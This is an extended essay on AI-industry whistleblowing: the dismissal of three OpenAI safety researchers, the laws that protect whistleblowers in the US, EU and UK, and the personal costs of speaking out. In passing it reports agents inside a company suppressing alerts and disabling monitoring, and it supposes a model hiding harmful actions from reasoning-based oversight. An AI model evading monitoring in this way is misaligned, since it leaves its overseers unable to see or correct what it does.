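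The three think the stated reasons were a pretext. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni has since been less certain. After the Journal's article appeared, The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quoted him as saying that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". This is a serious possibility, since a company that had suffered a humiliating break-in and then a leak might have punished people on poor evidence without wanting to silence anyone.

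Some facts favour OpenAI. It was investigating a real leak and had reason to look at people in contact with the suspected leaker. It had also tolerated considerable criticism before. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The strongest point for the researchers is that they say they never received a written explanation. Balesni publicly invited the company to send any specific concerns directly to the three of them. Doing so would have protected their privacy, but it might have weakened the company's position in a later lawsuit.

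Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which seems fair, since they limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But with the messages gone, he may be unable to show that they were harmless, and OpenAI may be unable to show that they were not. A company expecting lawsuits over the break-in would have another reason to object to the setting, because it would want its staff to keep records. OpenAI did not give this reason in its public statement of 9 October.

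Much of the disagreement may come from a gap between written policy and ordinary practice. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say they acted "within the working norms of the time". OpenAI accuses them of violating policies. Both can be true if many employees used Signal with outside researchers and managers let them. The cases of the other employees OpenAI questioned could be the most useful evidence. If some of them had used Signal in the same way, never criticised the company and kept their jobs, the researchers' claim would look much stronger. OpenAI has not said how it treated them.

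### The letter and the reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. It contained three recommendations:

1. OpenAI must keep its public commitment to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and must not use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it.
2. OpenAI must preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models.
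3. OpenAI must continue to support open dialogue between its own safety researchers and those outside.

They also asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. According to the Associated Press (2026), they wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Aschenbrenner had said much the same about his planning document. Both employees decided for themselves what was sensitive. A company could reasonably insist on making that decision itself, but if it never explains what counts as sensitive, its staff have to guess.

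OpenAI replied on X the next day. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied that the decisions were about "raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It agreed that the whole industry needed to preserve the monitoring of models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It did not set out the rules the three had asked for.

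Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the recommendations whether or not it meant it, so its support is poor evidence of motive. Its denial of retaliation is also poor evidence, since a company that had retaliated would deny it too. A description of one violation, even with the details removed, would be better evidence, but giving one could hurt the company. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him what he had done wrong, and Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse.

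In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI fired them two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that included a commitment to outside auditing. However, a promise to give auditors access through an agreed procedure does not entitle every employee to choose what to send them, and OpenAI says the misconduct went further than that. Koch, Turner and Scorah are also campaigning against self-regulation, and Koch founded AIWI.

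### Official questions

The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman on 29 October asked him eleven sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They could not compel him to reply, but Democrats will control House committees from January 2027 and could then subpoena the investigation's report.

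In the same letter, the lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives had replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Constantin does not name the two employees, but the case for retaliation would be stronger if either was among those dismissed.

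California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes no claim about the dismissals. But the case may force OpenAI to hand over records of the break-in, which Korbak and Balesni helped to investigate. Those records could show how managers responded to their work.

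Bonta also cited OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This supports the three researchers' warnings about monitoring, but it doesn't show why they lost their jobs, because a company can dismiss someone for unrelated misconduct even if their warnings were right.

### What staff can tell an evaluator

An external evaluator needs employees to explain what it is looking at. Suppose METR had access to Ruth's company and asked to see the tests of the new model. It might receive thousands of results for the version with the filter. Ruth could tell METR in one sentence that she had got past the filter and which test to repeat. But if she has just seen a colleague lose his job over how he talked to evaluators, she may answer only what she is asked.

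OpenAI was already worried about how much METR would see before it dismissed the three. The Journal reports that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak feared that METR would get too little access. Both concerns were reasonable, and written rules about what staff may share would help with them.

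Anthropic has since adopted a rule of this kind. In October it announced that METR staff would have "employee-like access", and that its employees should share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures (the models' internal designs). An employee who follows the rule is much less likely to lose her job over an accidental breach. But the warnings at OpenAI were partly about architectures, so an Anthropic employee with the same worry would still have to raise it with someone other than METR.

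On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, describes the agreements as useful but well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. The evaluators cannot read the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo may not publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

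The restriction on publishing has some merit, because employees can be wrong and a published remark could identify the person who made it. But it also gives OpenAI some control over what readers learn from its staff. Wang has said she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really happening. If she is right, the evaluators' interviews may produce little for OpenAI to confirm or refuse.

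### Evidence of a chilling effect

Most of the evidence that the dismissals have silenced others comes from the people who lost their jobs. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is in a good position to hear this, but he has a stake in the dispute, and colleagues who aren't afraid have less reason to contact him. Mowshowitz observed that nobody at OpenAI had commented publicly on the dispute. Employees may have been afraid, or their managers may have asked them not to discuss a personnel matter.

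In 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's treatment, so a dismissal can provoke people to speak as well as silence them. Some OpenAI staff also kept talking, and were among the anonymous sources for the Axios report in November. The dismissals may have had less effect on how many people spoke than on how many would give their names.

Comparing companies could give a rough estimate of the dismissals' effect. According to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, the three wrote that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition on pacing AI development. Suppose 250 of them signed a similar petition next year, while signatures at other companies fell by a tenth. A similar fall at OpenAI would have left about 360 signatures, so the dismissals might account for the other 110. The estimate would be rough because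 OpenAI's staff will have changed by then. The true effect could also be larger, since employees elsewhere have heard about the dismissals and may be less willing to sign too.

Companies could also publish the share of hotline reports that are anonymous. A fall in the total number of reports could mean that people are afraid or that they have fewer problems to report. If the total stayed the same while the anonymous share rose from 40% to 80%, fear would be the more likely explanation.

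Employees who keep quiet out of fear may not admit it when asked directly, but a survey method called a list experiment can estimate how many there are. Half the staff, chosen at random, receive four harmless statements, and the other half receive the same four plus "Since October I have kept a safety concern to myself for fear of losing my job". Everyone reports only how many statements are true, so no individual answer normally reveals anything. If the first half averaged 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of staff would have kept a concern to themselves. With 200 people in each half, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points, so the survey would need most of a large company to take part. An embedded evaluator could run the survey, but under terms like Apollo's it might need OpenAI's confirmation before publishing the result.

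## What the law protects

Even an employee who can prove that her company dismissed her for giving a warning may lose in court. A private employer in the United States can normally dismiss people for almost any reason, so she needs a law that protects her particular warning. Four questions decide whether she has one:

1. Whom does the law cover?
2. What may they report?
3. Who may receive the report?
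4. What can they win if the employer retaliates, and who has to prove what?

Whistleblower statutes protect an insider only if they cover her, what she reports and whom she tells. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that it is hard to predict when a judge will apply that rule, even with a lawyer's help.

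### California's general law

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee, public or private, who reports to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so a company could not defeat Ruth's claim by arguing that she was only doing her job. US federal employees have weaker protection on this point. A press release on Capitol Releases describes a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley to undo rulings that held those whose job is to report problems to a harder standard than other whistleblowers.

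The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a law or regulation, even if she turns out to be wrong. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation, which would help someone like Ruth, whose manager has seen the evidence. But if launching the model is legal and the employee knows it, section 1102.5 does not protect her. The section also does not stop employers from acting against employees who disclose trade secrets.

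An employee who wins can recover her losses and her lawyer's fees, and a court can add a penalty of up to $10,000.

### Proving retaliation

Under the next section of the Labor Code, 1102.6, the employee must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal, even if other reasons mattered more. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

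Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed Ruth anyway. Under the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", the company would win. Under the clear and convincing standard, it would probably lose, because the jury must find the company's explanation highly probable, though courts don't attach a percentage to this. The higher standard suits disputes in which the company holds nearly all the records. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code also helps employees by creating a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if the employer acts against them within 90 days of a protected report.

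*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law, the timing would largely satisfy her initial burden of proof, and OpenAI would need clear evidence for its own explanation. If she thought the launch was dangerous but legal, the burden of proof would not matter because she would have no claim under section 1102.5.

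### SB 53 and the employees it covers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended clear whistleblower protections to make AI companies more transparent. Three months later California enacted SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and protects whistleblowers who report some dangers even when no law has been broken.

SB 53 protects a report that a company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

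- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

An early draft set the threshold at 100 people, and the Institute for Law & AI objected that a model could give terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives without meeting the definition. The same is true of the enacted law. Ruth's loophole probably falls outside the law too, because a human attacker would use the model's plan, and the clause on cyberattacks covers only a model that acts without human oversight.

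The law also covers few people. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. Ruth, who tests models for dangerous abilities, probably qualifies. A researcher who works on pretraining, as Jacob Coxon did, probably doesn't, even if they understand the danger better than Ruth does. The definition does not mention contractors or board members.

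Other employees benefit indirectly from SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking either rule violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, whatever her job. If Ruth's company had promised in its framework never to launch a model whose safeguards had failed a test, she could report the launch as a violation.

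In their comments on the draft of the California report, Bullock and Arnold warned that protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 does not limit protection to such reports, but a precise framework still gives staff more violations to report than a vague one, and a company that fears whistleblowers can write a vague one.

### The anonymous channel

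Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give covered employees a way to report these dangers and violations to the company anonymously. The company must send whoever files a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. This is stricter than OpenAI's own review of safety concerns, which has no deadline. But a quarterly summary could reach Ruth's directors long after the launch.

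The channel carries reports only within the company. Outside the company, SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General or to a federal authority. It does not list the state's Office of Emergency Services. Because companies must report safety incidents to that office, an employee could easily assume that reports sent there are protected too.

SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports. It uses the same two-stage burden of proof as section 1102.6 and lets an employee ask a court to stop retaliation before the case is decided. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports received, which should give researchers some information about warnings that never reached the press.

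### Europe and Britain

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does, including employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a whistleblower's report.

Under the EU's whistleblower directive, insiders may report inside the company or go straight to an authority, for example through the AI Office's reporting tool. The directive protects them if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly violating them, and insiders may also report a breach that has not yet happened but is very likely to. The directive therefore protects some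 reports about lawful dangers, but the danger must still relate to something the AI Act regulates.

The burden of proof favours the whistleblower even more than California's does. She must show only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. A contract cannot waive these rights, and she is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law.

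The EU's whistleblower directive is most useful to people employed in the EU, such as Mistral's staff in Paris. Most AI researchers work in California. They can report to the EU's AI Office, but the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and a French or Irish court would struggle to get a Californian her job back.

Google DeepMind is based in London, outside the EU. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The disclosure doesn't have to show that anyone broke a law. But a British appeal tribunal has read "likely" in this part of the Act as more probable than not, which could exclude a 10% chance of catastrophe. The worker could reply that a 10% chance already endangers people.

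### What changes when a company is listed

Two US securities laws protect whistleblowers, and a stock market listing affects each law differently. The Dodd-Frank Act applies to companies whether or not they are listed. It protects people who report suspected securities violations to the SEC, and those who suffer retaliation can win reinstatement and double back pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Act does not protect someone who has told only their employer.

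The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule, to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026, but OpenAI's staff do not yet have it. An employee who suffers retaliation can win reinstatement, back pay and her legal costs. She needs to show only that her report was a contributing factor in her employer's action against her, and in 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that she does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. But she has only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, a deadline that is easy to miss while looking for work.

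A listed company must also regularly describe its business and risks to investors, which gives employees more statements to check. A danger that breaks no safety law can still make one of those statements misleading. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had misled them by describing security failures as a possibility after it had already discovered a serious one. If an AI company warned investors that its models might one day become hard to monitor, a researcher who knew that this had already happened could report the statement to the SEC. The omitted fact would have to matter to investors, so the report would be weak if the danger to the public didn't affect the share price.

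### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 has no whistleblower section, but New York's general law is already broader than California's. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who tell a supervisor or a public body about an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before going to a public body, they must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, but there are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger.

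Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking. Illinois is another exception, though few people who build frontier models work there. It has its own frontier AI law, but employees who report a danger don't need AI-specific protections, because the state's general Whistleblower Act covers anyone with a good-faith belief that an employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

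### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would give AI workers in every state similar protection. Grassley introduced it in May 2025. Its Senate supporters include the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, according to Senator Coons's office (2025).

The bill would protect reports of three kinds of problem:

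- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security weakness that could let somebody steal AI technology
- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security

The last of these covers dangers that break no law. Bullock and Arnold defend it with the example of Napster, a service that let people copy one another's music. When Napster started in 1999, nobody was sure whether it was legal, and by the time courts had decided, new services were using slightly different technology. The Supreme Court didn't reverse the rulings that favoured those services until 2005. AI companies could stay ahead of the law in the same way. But the wording would also require Ruth to reasonably believe that her company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger, and the company would cite the filter as its response.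 Her evidence that the filter doesn't work would matter as much as the original test.

Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and a worker's own boss among those who may receive a whistleblower's report. Legal 500 says the bill covers contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues describe contractor protection as an improvement in a later version.

The rights in the bill "may not be waived or altered by any contract", so a company could not use a confidentiality or exit agreement to take them away. The bill would also stop companies from making staff agree in advance to settle disputes over these rights in private arbitration, where the evidence usually stays out of public view.

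Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay and, according to Legal 500, would have six years to bring a claim. If Ruth earned $400,000 a year and won after 18 months without work, double back pay would come to $1.2 million, less than the $1.5 million of unvested equity in the earlier example. Her equity could start vesting again if she returned to her job, but if she couldn't face going back, much would depend on whether the court also compensated her for the lost shares. The bill offers no reward for a useful report.

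### Why the bill has not passed

Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the committee on health, education, labor and pensions has jurisdiction over his bill, as the Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains. In 2025 a coalition of 22 groups wrote to the health committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. They argued that industry insiders had often warned about risks before regulators did, and that much of what the insiders reported was dangerous but not yet illegal.

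In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual committee stage and debate. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 does not name an objector. Any single senator can block such a request, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains, so the failure is poor evidence of how many senators oppose the bill.

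The bill was still pending in November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. The new Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Because the bill has support in both parties, the change of majority may help mainly by letting people who want AI laws set the timetable.

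Nearly identical protections could also become law this winter through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed them as an amendment in June 2026. At the start of December, lawmakers had not settled the bill's final text and were also trying to add new limits on chip exports. If they leave the whistleblower amendment out, the protections can become law in this Congress only if the separate bill passes.

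### The House bills and state law

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its aims include whistleblower protection, safety testing and independent audits, according to Mondaq. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill stronger.

The draft would also pre-empt (override) state laws on how companies develop AI. This pre-emption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the drafters split the draft into separate bills because up to eight committees would otherwise have had to consider it. The rules for the most capable models went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "would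 be federalized".

If Congress overrode state AI safety laws, whistleblowers could be worse off for a while. SB 53's whistleblower protections are part of a frontier safety law, so a company could argue that Congress had overridden them too. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 apply to every industry and look much less likely to be overridden. But if Congress overrode SB 53's safety duties, section 1102.5 would no longer protect employees who reported that a company had broken them. The overall effect on whistleblowers would depend on whether new federal protections for them took effect at the same time.

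Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, though Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. That would be better for whistleblowers, but courts might struggle to decide which of two whistleblower laws is stricter. For example, a federal law could cover everyone but guarantee no anonymous channel, while SB 53 guarantees one to the few employees it covers.

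### Telling an evaluator, then a regulator

Omar, a hypothetical researcher at Ruth's company, studies whether people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes. In the company's last model, the written reasoning revealed what the model was doing in 90% of his tests, but in the new one it does so in 55%. The company has broken no law. Omar reports the drop to METR, which the company has contracted to evaluate the model, and the company fires him. In a second version, he reports it to a regulator instead.

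| Law | He tells METR | He tells a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | No protection | No protection unless he reasonably believes there was a violation |
| SB 53 | No protection | Protected if he is a covered employee and reasonably sees a catastrophic risk |
| EU directive | No protection | Protected if he reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose |
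| US securities law | No protection | No protection unless he reasonably believes the company misled investors |
| New York section 740 | No protection | Protected if he reasonably sees a substantial and specific danger, normally after telling a supervisor |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Possibly protected | Protected if he believes in good faith that the danger is substantial and specific |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Protected if the company authorised the conversation and he reasonably believes people are in danger | Depends partly on whether the government has listed that regulator for the subject |
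| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | No protection | Protected if he reasonably believes the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

The answers assume that each law applies to him, so the New York row, for example, is filled in as if he worked there. As a California employee, he would have no protection under any law now in force for telling METR, although METR may be the only recipient able to check his result within days. Lawmakers wrote these lists of recipients mainly with bosses and officials in mind, rather than evaluators such as METR. The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI show that this is a practical problem.

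Two of the laws could protect some reports to outside evaluators such as METR. The Illinois act covers some reports to a supervisor in an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor tells the employer about the report. A manager at METR might count. The British act treats a disclosure to an outsider as a disclosure to the employer if the worker followed a procedure that the employer had authorised. A written rule like Anthropic's, which tells staff what they may share with METR, could therefore give a researcher in London more protection than one in San Francisco. California could copy the British clause or add approved evaluators to its list of recipients.

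Protection can also depend on who the evaluator is. The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. Telling its staff would count as telling a federal authority under SB 53, so Omar could be protected for telling them something he could not safely tell METR.

If he reports to a regulator, his case depends on whether his evidence shows enough danger. The best guide is the case of Teresa Chambers, the US Park Police chief who told a newspaper that staff shortages were putting the public at risk. To decide whether she had described a substantial and specific danger, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It ruled for her in 2010, partly because she had linked fewer patrols on a particular road to more accidents.

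Omar's evidence is less complete. The harm could be enormous, but a fall from 90% to 55% does not show that it is likely or when it would happen. His claim would be stronger if he could describe a task on which the model had hidden a harmful action and give the date the company planned to let it work unsupervised. That evidence would also bring his claim closer to SB 53's category of a model evading control.

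The assumption that nobody has broken a law is also less realistic than it was in 2024. If the company promised in its published framework to keep the model's reasoning readable, SB 53 may make the change illegal. If the company sells the model in Europe, the AI Act requires it to assess and reduce serious risks. Omar should read both before deciding whom to tell, because reporting even one broken promise could protect him under section 1102.5, which doesn't require him to prove any danger.

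### Objections

Critics can fairly complain that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for companies to know which reports they must tolerate. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal whistleblower law has used the phrase for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The standard isn't new, but it can still be unpredictable because courts have mostly applied it to kinds of harm that have happened before, such as traffic accidents. The uncertainty also hurts employees, who have to guess whether a report is protected before they make it. An agency could reduce it by publishing examples of dangers that qualify, such as a failed safeguard on a model that is about to launch.

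A numerical threshold like SB 53's may be harder to use, even though it looks clearer. Omar would have to decide whether a model could plausibly cause 51 serious injuries or only 49, and he couldn't determine that from any test of written reasoning.

Companies also fear that reports will expose their trade secrets. The bill therefore doesn't protect disclosures to the press or watchdog groups, a drawback that Bullock and Arnold accept. A secure government office for receiving reports would reassure companies further. But the bill may not protect employees from trade secret lawsuits. Its ban on waivers deals with contracts, and a company can sue over a trade secret without relying on a contract. The existing federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials applies only to suspected violations of law. Unless Congress extended that immunity, an employee who revealed a trade secret to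 report a lawful danger might keep her job but still be sued.

The two-stage burden of proof also gives an honest company a defence against an employee who expects to lose her job and reports a danger to prevent it. If Ruth's managers had given her two written warnings about missed deadlines in March, and she had reported the loophole in June, they could produce the warnings and show that they had dismissed other people with similar records. Ruth would also need to have reasonably believed that the danger was real, so an invented report would not be protected.

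The defence works less well for a company that keeps poor records. If a manager avoided recording an employee's poor work out of kindness, the company may be unable to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, so some poor performers will keep their jobs for longer. Lawmakers could lower the employer's standard of proof to "more likely than not", but that would also help companies that invent a reason afterwards. The stricter standard seems better for AI companies, because they can start keeping good records now, while a dismissed researcher cannot obtain the company's files without first bringing a case.

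## The personal cost and stress of speaking out

A whistleblower can lose years of her working life to a court case, even if she wins. The strain usually starts before she has told anyone. Ruth has about ten days left, and she can't describe the fault to her closest friend without breaking her confidentiality agreement.

### Before anyone answers

People often deal with a worry about work by talking it over. If Ruth says only that something is wrong, her friend can sympathise but can't tell her whether she is right. Her colleagues could, but one of them has already shrugged. So she goes over the same argument alone at night, which tires her and gives her no new evidence.

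The size of the danger can make the stress worse. An accountant who finds a false invoice can probably stop thinking about it for an evening, but an employee who believes that her company may help to kill thousands of people, or everyone, may feel that taking an evening off is irresponsible. She may feel a great responsibility to prevent the harm while knowing that her report has only a small chance of changing anything.

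Once Ruth seriously considers reporting the fault, the stress comes from having two bad options. If she reports it, she may lose her job, and if she keeps quiet, she helps to launch a model she thinks is dangerous. Her family would share some of the financial loss. When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, he risked equity worth about $2 million, which AIWI puts at 85% of his family's net worth at the time.

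After reporting a concern, a whistleblower has to wait for a response. VoiceGuard's *Needs Analysis*, part of an EU-funded project, describes internal reports disappearing into a "black hole" of silence. It draws on interviews with 16 whistleblowers in six EU countries in late 2025 and on the views of 32 experts. The silence is stressful partly because whistleblowers can't tell whether anyone is acting on their report. Ruth's Compliance team might be testing the filter, or it might have closed her case on the first day.

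A company can reduce this stress with little effort by telling the employee when she will next hear something. The monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires should help during a long investigation, but Ruth's first update might arrive after the launch. Some evidence from Luxembourg suggests that internal reporting can go better. All five whistleblowers VoiceGuard interviewed there had used internal channels, and some had succeeded, though five people found through professional networks aren't a representative sample of the country.

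### The employer's reaction

The most detailed early study of how employers treat whistleblowers is *Whistleblowing* (1993), an article in the British Medical Journal by the Australian psychiatrist Jean Lennane. She surveyed 25 men and 10 women who had exposed corruption or a danger to the public between a few months and more than 20 years earlier. All 35 had suffered for it. Employers had dismissed eight and demoted ten, and ten had resigned or retired early because the treatment had made them ill. Complaining internally did not protect them. For 29 of them, retaliation began immediately after their first complaint, which was internal, and only 17 ever approached the media.

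Dismissal was often the end of a longer process. *The canary down the mine* (Lennane, 1995) describes employers isolating whistleblowers who were still at work, giving them impossible tasks or nothing to do, and making some of them see psychiatrists. A psychiatric referral can frighten an employee and discredit her, because colleagues may conclude that her report was a symptom of mental illness. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which employers used such referrals as a reprisal against 10% to 42% of whistleblowers. Someone who says that AI may kill everyone would be an easy target for this tactic, although no AI company is publicly known to have used it.

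Smaller acts can be stressful because the employee can't tell whether they are retaliation. Ruth's manager might leave her out of a meeting because he is angry with her, or because the meeting is about prices. If she treats every slight as retaliation, she will soon distrust people who mean her no harm, but if she ignores them all, she may miss the pattern a lawyer would need to prove her case. A dated list of what happened, without guesses about motive, would help with both problems.

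Lennane observed that most of the whistleblowers her organisation knew had rarely questioned authority before. She thought the response to their disclosures hurt them more than it hurt natural rebels because it destroyed their belief in the system. Employees who joined an AI company to make AI safer might react similarly. Lennane also argued that a crushing response to a junior employee proves that corruption reaches the top of the organisation, but managers who sincerely believe an accusation is false can also be vindictive.

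In 1999, the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe published the largest of the older studies, which covered 394 American whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and stayed silent. Rothschild described the results to Joshi (2005) in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*. Of those who reported internally, 69% were fired or forced to resign or retire, compared with about 84% of those who reported outside. Many people go outside only after their employer has begun to punish them, so the difference doesn't show that going outside caused the extra dismissals.

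### Life afterwards

In Rothschild and Miethe's study, 84% of whistleblowers said they had suffered severe depression or anxiety. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common these problems are among similar people who never blew the whistle. Van der Velden and colleagues were the first to make such a comparison with standard questionnaires.

They questioned 27 Dutch whistleblowers, all of whom had eventually reported outside their organisations. They matched each one with five people from a national survey panel by sex, age group, education and household, and drew three other groups from the same panel. Everyone answered the same five questions about their mental health over the past month. The researchers counted a score as severe if it fell in roughly the worst fifth of all 686 people's scores.

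| Group | Number of people | Share with severe problems |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 27 | 44% |
| People with a full or partial work disability | 194 | 34% |
| Cancer patients | 130 | 24% |
| Matched controls | 135 | 7% |
| Physically healthy people | 200 | 4% |

Twelve of the 27 whistleblowers had severe problems, six times the rate among the matched controls. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 63%, but even 28% is four times the controls' rate. The comparison with disabled people is less certain, because at their rate nine of the whistleblowers would still have had severe problems. That difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for employment and other factors, and nobody in the disability group had a job.

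The whistleblowers also completed a longer questionnaire on anxiety, depression, distrust of others, agoraphobia and poor sleep. About 85% had severe symptoms of at least one kind. Many people in the general population would too, because the test classes the worst 20% of them as severe on each scale. If the five problems were unrelated, 67% of people would be severe on at least one. The problems tend to occur together, so the real figure is lower than that, though still above 20%. The difference is clearer with a stricter threshold, the worst 5% on each scale. Of the whistleblowers, 48% scored that badly on at least one scale, compared with at most 25% of the general population.

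These problems may last for years. About half of the Dutch group had blown the whistle before 2012, at least four years before the survey, and they were doing no better than the rest. Medical Xpress (2018) reported this as a sign that many whistleblowers suffer from chronic problems. However, with only 13 or 14 people in each half, the study could easily have missed an improvement. Lennane's results suggest a partial recovery. The 29 people in her survey with stress symptoms recalled having an average of 5.3 symptoms each at first, and still had 3.6 when surveyed.

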